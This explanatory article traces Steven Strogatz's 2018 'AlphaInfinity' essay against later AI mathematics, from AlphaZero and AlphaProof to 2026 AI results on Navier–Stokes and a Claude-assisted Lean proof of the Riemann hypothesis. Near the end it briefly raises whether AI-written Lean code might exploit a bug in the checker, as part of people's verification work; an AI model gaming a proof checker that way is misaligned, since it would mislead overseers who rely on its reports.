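# Steven Strogatz's "AlphaInfinity" and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

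## What did Strogatz predict in 2018?

AlphaInfinity is a hypothetical computer program that could solve problems in any field, including mathematics. Steven Strogatz, a professor of mathematics at Cornell University, introduced the idea in *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, an essay that The New York Times published on 26 December 2018. He adapted the essay from *Infinite Powers*, his popular book on calculus. He named the program after AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind had built to play board games. Strogatz expected such a machine to give people a period of deep understanding, and then to improve beyond what they could understand.

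In August 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was still perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on it. That November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved it in computer-checked code with no readable exposition. Strogatz's essay is more hopeful than the summary people sometimes give of it, in which a machine proves the hypothesis in a way no one can follow. Comparing the essay with events requires separating its parts first.

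### The evidence from chess

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a hundred-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer championship. Each side had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of the 28 with the white pieces, which move first.

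Strogatz uses this score and stresses that AlphaZero never lost. By the time he wrote, however, DeepMind had published the results of a much longer match in Science. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest, according to Scientific American. Strogatz cites the Science paper as the answer to critics who had complained that Stockfish played the first match without its book of memorized openings, but the unbeaten record comes from the match they criticized. The longer match makes AlphaZero look less invincible, but it is better evidence of superiority because AlphaZero won about 26 games for each one it lost.

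Strogatz's figures for speed also differ a little from those in the 2017 paper. He says AlphaZero examined 60 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, while Silver and colleagues give 80 thousand and 70 million. Both sets of figures have Stockfish examining roughly a thousand times as many positions as AlphaZero, and his argument depends on that ratio. If AlphaZero won while examining so few positions, it must have been choosing well which ones to examine.

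Strogatz goes further and describes AlphaZero's play as insightful. He contrasts AlphaZero, which found its own principles, with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second using principles programmed by human experts. AlphaZero also took risks. In one game, it withdrew its queen to a far corner of the board in the middle of an attack, a strange-looking move that left Stockfish without a defence.

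Strogatz first writes that AlphaZero "seemed to express insight", which is a fair remark about its style. He drops the "seemed" when he writes that AlphaInfinity would have supreme insight "like its ancestor". Match results measure how strongly a program plays. They are consistent with AlphaZero having insight into chess, but also with a program that chose moves very well without anything a grandmaster would recognise as a reason.

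### The argument and its separate claims

AlphaZero could not explain what it had discovered about chess. Strogatz finds this the frustrating thing about machine learning in general, because people do not know why the programs work and so do not know whether to trust them. People want insight as well as answers, and he expected this to be a lasting source of tension between them and computers.

Strogatz points out that mathematicians had already met this problem. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough, under certain reasonable conditions, to color any map so that neighboring countries have different colors. The proof, which Strogatz dates to 1977, relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. It annoyed many mathematicians, who already believed the theorem and had hoped to learn why it was true.

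Strogatz offers AlphaInfinity as the cure for this annoyance. He asks the reader to imagine that AlphaZero has evolved into a general problem-solver, whose proofs would be as elegant as AlphaZero's games and would also show why their theorems were true. The second ability does not obviously follow from the first, since AlphaZero played elegant games but could explain none of them. In the essay's defence, a proof can include its reasons on the page, and a beautiful proof often does explain its theorem, whereas a beautiful queen move may leave even an expert guessing. Still, Strogatz supposes that the machine will learn to explain and does not say how.

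The good period "may not last", because machines will keep getting faster while human neurons still work on a scale of milliseconds. Strogatz then supposes that there are deep patterns in gene regulation, the progress of cancer, the immune system and the behaviour of subatomic particles that only an intelligence far superior to ours could find. A machine that found them would be like an oracle. Scientists could confirm its predictions by experiment without understanding why they were right, and would be reduced to spectators. He adds that they might eventually stop minding, since humans managed without much insight for most of 300,000 years and AlphaInfinity would be curing their diseases.

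The essay thus contains at least six claims, which could turn out true or false separately:

1. A general problem-solver will develop out of AlphaZero.
2. It will find beautiful proofs.
3. Its proofs will show people why theorems are true, and this will begin a new era of insight for mathematicians and scientists.
4. That era may be short, because machines will keep getting faster and people will not.
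5. Afterwards people will be able to check the machine's answers but not to understand why they are right.
6. People may in the end cease to care.

Strogatz also predicts the order of events, with the explanations coming before the incomprehension. He dates the arrival of AlphaInfinity only as "perhaps in the not too distant future," which would fit eight years and might fit thirty. He gives no timing for the later decline.

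Strogatz never names the Riemann hypothesis in the essay. His mathematical example is the four-color theorem. (He also left Riemann's work out of the history in *Infinite Powers*, explaining in The Believer's *An Interview with Steven Strogatz* that he wanted the book to suit readers who might not know high-school algebra.) The popular summary also combines proofs with the oracle, which the essay keeps separate. Proofs appear in the hopeful stage, where people can follow them. The oracle's subjects are all scientific, and people check its answers against experiments and observations. No experiment can establish a theorem about infinitely many numbers, so an oracle in mathematics would need some other kind of check.

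### Proofs, proof assistants and the Riemann hypothesis

A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted starting points, called axioms, to the statement being proved. A short example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide). Multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list of primes is complete. This proof is explanatory, meaning that someone who has followed it knows why the primes never run out, as well as that they never do.

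Mathematicians write proofs for one another and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in a precise language with fixed rules so that software called a proof assistant can check it. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, explained on Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) that human experts build these programs, without using AI, to go through the logic of a proof line by line.

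Lean is the proof assistant behind most of the recent AI proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described it to Strogatz in 2022 in *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, an episode of the Quanta Magazine podcast that Strogatz hosts. Lean translates whatever the user types into steps that rest directly on the axioms, which can take a surprising amount of work. For example, a schoolchild can expand (x + y)² into x² + 2xy + y² in one step, but doing so from the axioms takes about 20 lines. Lean's users therefore write small programs, called "tactics", that fill in such lines automatically. They also share a library of results, Mathlib, so that nobody has to start from nothing. The checking depends on a core of code that is deliberately small, so a skeptical computer scientist could read it.

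A proof that passes this test is correct to a standard that journal referees seldom reach, but it could still run to millions of valid lines without helping readers understand why the theorem holds. Formal checking can therefore confirm an oracle's answers in mathematics without explaining them, as Strogatz expected experiments to do in science.

The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann published in 1859, concerns how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these densities as far as x gives an estimate, called the logarithmic integral, of how many primes lie below x. For x equal to one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130.

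Riemann linked the possible size of such errors to the zeta function, which for large enough s is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. He extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied its zeros, the values of s at which it equals zero. Some are easy to find, such as −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. The hypothesis, as stated in the Institute for Advanced Study's *From Prime Numbers to Nuclear Physics and Beyond*, is that all the remaining zeros, called "nontrivial", have real part 1/2.

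Each nontrivial zero adds a kind of wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's height grows like x raised to the power of that zero's real part. If every real part is 1/2, the errors stay close to the size of √x, but a single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually produce far larger ones. In 1976 the mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for all x above 2,657. At one million, this limit is about 1,000 × 13.8 / 25.1, or 550, and the actual error is 130.

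We can count the primes below a million without the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is valuable because it also covers every larger number, including those too large for any count to reach, and no number of successful checks could have established that.

### Strogatz's views from 2022 to 2026

In the conversation with Buzzard, Strogatz asked whether computers would put mathematicians out of work by out-thinking them as well as out-computing them. He again used chess as his example. In 2018 he had admired AlphaZero for using judgement to beat a faster opponent, but now he took Deep Blue as proof that speed can make up for a lack of imagination, as long as the field is narrow enough.

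Buzzard agreed about chess but had doubts about mathematics. A program that plays against itself finds out who won and can learn from its mistakes, whereas a mathematician halfway through a proof often can't tell whether they are getting closer. He also thought that his own field, number theory, had depended on people inventing the right concepts over many years, and he was not convinced that computers could do the same. He did not discuss the era of shared insight.

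The hopeful stage was missing again in 2025, when Strogatz told Science Friday that "the days when we will understand math may be numbered". He thought computers would soon produce impressive and correct mathematics that nobody could understand, and people would sit before these oracles with their mouths open. Science Friday replayed the remark in March 2026 for Riehl and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who were both less gloomy. This is the closest of Strogatz's statements to the popular summary of AlphaInfinity. He had moved the oracle from science into mathematics and placed it in the near future. But the replayed clip is only a few sentences long, which isn't enough to conclude that he had given up the hopeful stage altogether.

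In mid-2026, in Quanta Magazine's *What Is the Positive Grassmannian and Why Does It Show Up Everywhere?*, Strogatz told his co-host, the physicist Janna Levin, that he was "of two minds" about whether AI would make people like them obsolete. The programs still lacked common sense in many areas, but work that follows explicit rules, as much of mathematics does, seemed to him more exposed than plumbing or caregiving. He also wondered whether understanding is overrated. If the aim is to predict nature or save a patient's life, understanding may be only a means to it, and a treatment that works without anyone knowing why is still worth having. Others would reply that science without understanding is hardly science, and Strogatz said he could see both sides. In 2018 he had only speculated that people might stop missing insight, whereas now he was asking whether they would be right to.

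In July, Strogatz returned to the hopeful stage in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). He predicted "a glorious golden age of science where we will understand", with discoveries coming from AI systems and from people working with them over the next five, ten or 15 years. This keeps the essay's order of events and adds a rough timetable. But he also said he believed in his heart that people would lose their place at the cutting edge "very soon", which leaves less time for the golden age. After that, people might still discover things for themselves, as he had done in high school, but the discoveries would not be new to the world.

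Strogatz was less bleak about mathematics earlier in the episode. He told the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that pure mathematics would probably "expire" before applied mathematics did, that perhaps neither would, and that people might get a few more centuries of pleasure from the subject if they went back to nature for inspiration. He used the phrase "our days are numbered" again, but about scientists' chances of working out how AI systems function.

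Three days later, on 26 July, Strogatz and Levin led a public discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, which became Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). He told the panel it was obvious to him that AI would surpass people at solving problems, ask questions that people found interesting, and explain mathematics better than Martin Gardner, the celebrated popular mathematics writer. He expected humans to keep their better taste in problems only briefly, though some colleagues were consoling themselves that it would last.

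The prediction that a machine will explain better than Gardner is hard to reconcile with the prediction of an oracle whose results people cannot understand. In 2018 AlphaZero could not communicate what it had found. If a machine can explain its results that well and people still cannot understand them, the reason must lie in the results or in the people. Slow neurons might be the reason, but slowness alone only makes learning take longer. For the oracle to be permanent, there must be important truths with no explanation simple enough for a human being to absorb in a lifetime. That may well be so, but Strogatz has assumed it each time without arguing for it.

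The panel did not accept all his premises. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University, the president of the American Mathematical Society, agreed that AI could already write interesting things but wanted evidence that people would no longer have a role. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University hoped for a golden age in which mathematicians would learn a great deal from what AI found. Strogatz mainly wanted to know whether mathematics would still be fun once machines did all of it better. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study replied that in graduate school he had met people who were much better at mathematics than he thought he would ever be, and he had been happy to spend his life on it anyway.

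## How did AI get from chess to research mathematics?

Strogatz supposed that AlphaZero would itself evolve into a general problem-solver, which happened only in part. DeepMind applied AlphaZero's way of learning to mathematics in a program called AlphaProof, but the systems that solved famous open problems in 2026 are large language models, which learn first from human writing.

### How AlphaZero learned

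AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a position, it produces a probability for each possible move and a value that estimates how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.

The search improves on the network's initial estimates. It follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, applies the network there, and uses the resulting value to update its estimate of every move along the line. It repeats this many times, favoring moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have turned out well so far, and moves it has seldom tried. The moves it visits most are usually better than those the network would have chosen alone.

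The training data come from self-play. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, choosing each move by search, until the rules decide the result. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the following quantity, which Silver and colleagues call the loss, as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the actual result and v is the value the network predicted. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term pulls the network's probability for each move, pₐ, towards the search's probability, πₐ. The last term discourages very large parameters. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

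AlphaZero began by playing at random. In chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, called TPUs, were generating games for it. Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, so they called the algorithm general. But they trained a separate copy for each game, and, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Only the learning method was general, so if anything was going to evolve into AlphaInfinity, it was that method.

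### What chess has and mathematics lacks

A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves to choose from, and the game ends with an indisputable result. The next step in a proof could be almost anything a person might write down, and in ordinary mathematics only a skilled reader can tell whether the proof is finished and correct. Mathematics also lacks the opponent that self-play provides, which improves at the same rate as the player and so keeps the games from becoming too easy or hopelessly hard.

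A proof assistant can supply the missing result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats the proof assistant Lean as a one-player game. The position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. Each move is one of Lean's tactics. Lean runs the tactic and either rejects it or produces a new position, and the player wins when no goals remain. The player loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

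Lean doesn't shorten the list of possible moves. Hubert and colleagues give the example of the tactic "let p := minFac (n! + 1)", which defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. By the same reasoning as in Euclid's proof, p must be larger than n, so this line contains the main idea of a proof that there are infinitely many primes. No rulebook could list such a move in advance, but a language model can write it because it produces text.

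The lack of an opponent also makes it harder to generate training material. Every game of chess starts from the same position, and self-play generates all the others. Mathematics has no single starting position, so AlphaProof needed a very large supply of problems from somewhere else.

### AlphaProof

David Silver and Thomas Hubert, both lead authors on the AlphaZero paper, also worked on AlphaProof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaZero started from the rules alone, whereas AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then trained on 300,000 examples of the tactics people had used in Mathlib.

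The team collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translate them into Lean. Because it produced several translations of each problem, they ended up with around 80 million formal statements. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly at the first attempt. The errors mattered less than one might expect, since a bad translation is still a definite statement to prove or disprove.

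AlphaProof attempted these statements repeatedly, with random instructions to prove or disprove each one. The network learned from successful attempts, and the system discarded the failures. A scheduling program gave priority to statements that AlphaProof had never tried or could solve only some of the time. This partly replaced the evenly matched opponent in chess by keeping the work near the limit of what AlphaProof could do. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the translations took another 100,000.

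When it searches for a proof, AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Buzzard had doubted whether a program could know, halfway through a proof, that it was getting closer, and this estimate is an attempt to tell it. At each point the search chooses the tactic with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)

Here Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, P is based on the probability the network gives the tactic, N counts the visits to the current position, n counts the visits that tried this tactic, and c sets the balance between the two parts. An untried tactic gets a bonus that shrinks each time the search tries it. If a tactic splits the goal into several, AlphaProof must prove all of them, and its search favours the one that looks hardest. AlphaProof can keep its whole tree of attempts and return to any branch, because it never has to commit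 to a move and wait for a reply as AlphaZero did.

When more searching was not enough to solve the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on each one. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practised on these together with the original. Hubert and colleagues tested this on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry. AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of search on one TPU, 44% with 12 hours of search, and 58% when it could also train on variants for an average of 500 TPU-days per problem. Even with this extra training, it solved about 76% of the number theory problems but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

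### Three Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the problems and scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who helped mark the solutions, said one of its constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art."

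AlphaProof worked under much easier conditions than the students did. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each one it solved, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini produced hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

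A year later, language models reached gold-medal standard without Lean. Google DeepMind (2025) entered an advanced version of Gemini, which read the problems in English and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, and the contest's coordinators marked its proofs. OpenAI did not enter. It tested its own model on the same problems and got the same score, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). That model also had the students' time limit and no internet access or other tools.

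Hubert and colleagues had not expected this. They wrote that the Olympiad "has so far remained out of reach" for language models, in a paper that appeared in Nature four months after the 2025 contest but was evidently written earlier. They preferred Lean because nobody could reliably check a long argument in prose by machine. That was a fair worry, and people still had to do the marking in 2025, but the models found correct proofs anyway.

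Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes Google as saying that it had trained its model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI described its model as a general one that it had not built for the Olympiad.

In July 2026 AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks on the Olympiad, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu said the rules of the test forbade any human help. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* adds that Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the same problems to four other models and that each scored 42 out of 42. After these results, the Olympiad was no longer useful for telling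 the best systems apart.

### From contests to open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions that use a limited set of ideas. Hubert and colleagues acknowledged that research would be a harder test, since it often requires inventing new concepts. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, falls between olympiad problems and research. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

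OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* provides some evidence from partway through the rise in scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the Tier 4 problems overall, but 55% of those that Epoch had kept from OpenAI and only 25% of the others. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but cheating would have produced the opposite pattern. The benchmark is also limited because a model can get the correct answer without a complete proof.

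In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that this can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

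OpenAI began by having some groups of AI agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others try to prove that they can break down. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, look things up and message others in its group. OpenAI also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas from group to group.

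The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problem and decided where to concentrate the effort.

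Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged that word of their unpublished method had reached OpenAI before the company ran its model, Scientific American reported. OpenAI says it had heard only a rumor of a solution and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. In its announcement, the company wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

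In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and proved, with extensive help from AI, that a breakdown can occur without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, almost all of which came from a single agent given a single prompt rather than from 10,000 agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about one in 11. OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% of the results came with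 a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

A broader count, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), appeared in December. It found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, by AI or by people relying heavily on it. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, which measures fame better than difficulty. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples to conjectures, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

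### How much of AlphaZero is left

Reinforcement learning, which means trying things and strengthening whatever leads to a good result, is clearly still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to it and to pre-training on large amounts of data. The companies say much less about how results are scored during training, so it is hard to know how much of the scoring depends on formal proof.

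OpenAI's agents still used search, but in a looser form than AlphaZero. They tried many approaches in parallel and dropped the weaker ones, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention anything like AlphaZero's search tree, which counted visits to each move. OpenAI's researchers also used an easier, related problem, the Euler equations, to approach a harder one, much as AlphaProof practiced on variants of a problem. However, AlphaProof learned from the easier problems by changing its network, while OpenAI's researchers put the Euler solution into the agents' instructions.

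Today's models no longer start from nothing or learn through self-play as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, but AlphaProof needed human mathematics, and today's models start with an enormous quantity of human writing on every subject. That writing also made them more general, so one model can now write software and prove theorems, while AlphaZero needed a new network for each board game. The role of Lean has changed too. AlphaProof needed Lean at every step, but the Navier–Stokes agents found their proof first and left the formal version to another model.

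## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved, and how was the proof checked?

Claude's first serious attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in the summer of 2026, failed. The November proof used a different method, and a mathematician guided the model towards it.

### The attempt in August

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the task. Two subagents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. The model produced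 31 million tokens in all. After the first request, Sumner mostly sent messages like "keep going".

The effort did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of nontrivial zeros on the critical line (the complex numbers with real part 1/2) from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude obtained this result by combining recent work of Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000.

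The argument uses a quadratic form, an expression built from squares and products, such as x² − y². Zeros on the line contribute positively to Claude's form, and zeros off the line contribute negatively. Claude used two totals calculated from the primes to bound the form's rank, which is the fewest squares needed to write it. In the simplest inequality of this kind, if a list of real numbers adds up to T and their squares add up to S, at least T²/S of the numbers must be nonzero. For example, a list with T = 10 and S = 20 has at least five nonzero entries.

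However, even proving that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not prove the hypothesis, as Howlett explains in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. The percentage describes the long run, so infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0%. Perfect squares, for example, make up 10% of the first hundred whole numbers but only 0.1% of the first million, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. Zeros off the line could be just as rare, and a single one would make the hypothesis false. James Maynard of the University of Oxford thought Claude's paper contained a real new idea, but saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis.

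Another AI result, from between August and November, applies to every nontrivial zero. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) mentions a proof that these zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line, so their real parts are between 1/8 and 7/8. Before this proof, nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Aaronson wrote on 20 November that Quanta Magazine had covered the proof the day before, but the article he links to is dated 19 October.

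Aaronson thought this bound already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have. But the full hypothesis limits the error in the prime count much more tightly. At x = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, the new bound allows an error of about x^(7/8), or 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis allows about √x, or 10¹².

### The announcement on 20 November

Levent Alpöge is a number theorist and a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic. On 20 November he posted a four-page note on his website (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). He wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, and that the method also settled the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

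He published no paper, only an archive of Lean code in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. Aaronson puts its length at 17.4 million lines, and Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, gives 17,507,967. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this is about seven times the size of Mathlib and that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, many from established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib, so the proof's length is a poor measure of how much of it is new.

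There was also a draft in English, written with Claude, of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge decided not to publish it. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said its length surprised him more than the claim did.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) announced the proof together with two results on fluid flow and ranked the three by how well people had understood them. The Euler result had a readable proof, and the Navier–Stokes result had a paper that still needed work. The Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof existed only in Lean, though Tao noted that people could at least ask its human author about it.

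### The mathematical strategy

Alpöge's note describes the argument only in fragments. The argument derives from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed for a problem about finite number systems, in which an equation such as y² = x³ + x has finitely many solutions. An analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, proved long ago, limits how much the number of solutions can differ from its expected value.

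Stepanov's method is to construct a nonzero polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at x = 3. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting multiplicity. If it has a zero of multiplicity at least m at each of N solutions, then mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m. A polynomial of low degree with zeros of high multiplicity therefore gives a strong limit on the number of solutions.

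The usual test for multiplicity is to differentiate. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at 3. Whole numbers have no such derivative, so it is not obvious what multiplicity could mean in a problem about primes. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who compares finding it to "differentiating whole numbers".

The new proof uses theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. The proof chains many lifts together, and each one serves as extra multiplicity. The lifts are applied to the von Mangoldt sum, which adds ln p for every power of a prime p up to some limit X. For X = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 7.83. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to this sum staying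 within roughly √X of X. Claude suggested that the number of lifts should also be about √X, or on the order of 1,000 lifts for a limit of one million.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has reconstructed more of the logic in a draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two further estimates. He proves the two estimates from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to 13 simpler statements but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the central step.

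Other descriptions mostly list the mathematics the proof uses, without explaining how the parts fit together. Tao's first impression was that the proof used the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

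### Alpöge's part and Claude's

Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months, but the note's timeline covers only the six weeks from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that used a Stepanov-style determinant, to 16 November. Alpöge writes that he was combining two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler problem where both ideas already worked, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

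In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine" chains of theta lifts, and he credits Claude specifically with their length. He gives this as one example of tens of surprising contributions. Maier reads the note as giving Claude more credit, for the whole idea of imitating multiplicity by such a chain.

Strogatz told The Washington Post that the proof was the work of "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", a remark that Alberto Romero quotes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026). The comparison suits the early stages, when Alpöge chose the analogy and knew which simpler problem to start from. In August, Sumner had supplied encouragement but no mathematics, and Claude's result did not come near a proof. The comparison suits the later stages less well, because Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered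 large parts of the argument. In Strogatz's essay, AlphaInfinity worked without any human guidance.

This account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and had gone public the day before the announcement. He said the cynical reading of the timing was false. An author who wanted the credit for himself would be unlikely to have written the note this way, but an Anthropic employee might still give Claude too much credit. Whether the proof is correct does not depend on his account.

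### How people checked the proof

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard explained how to judge AI-written Lean code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He asked whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered these questions in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

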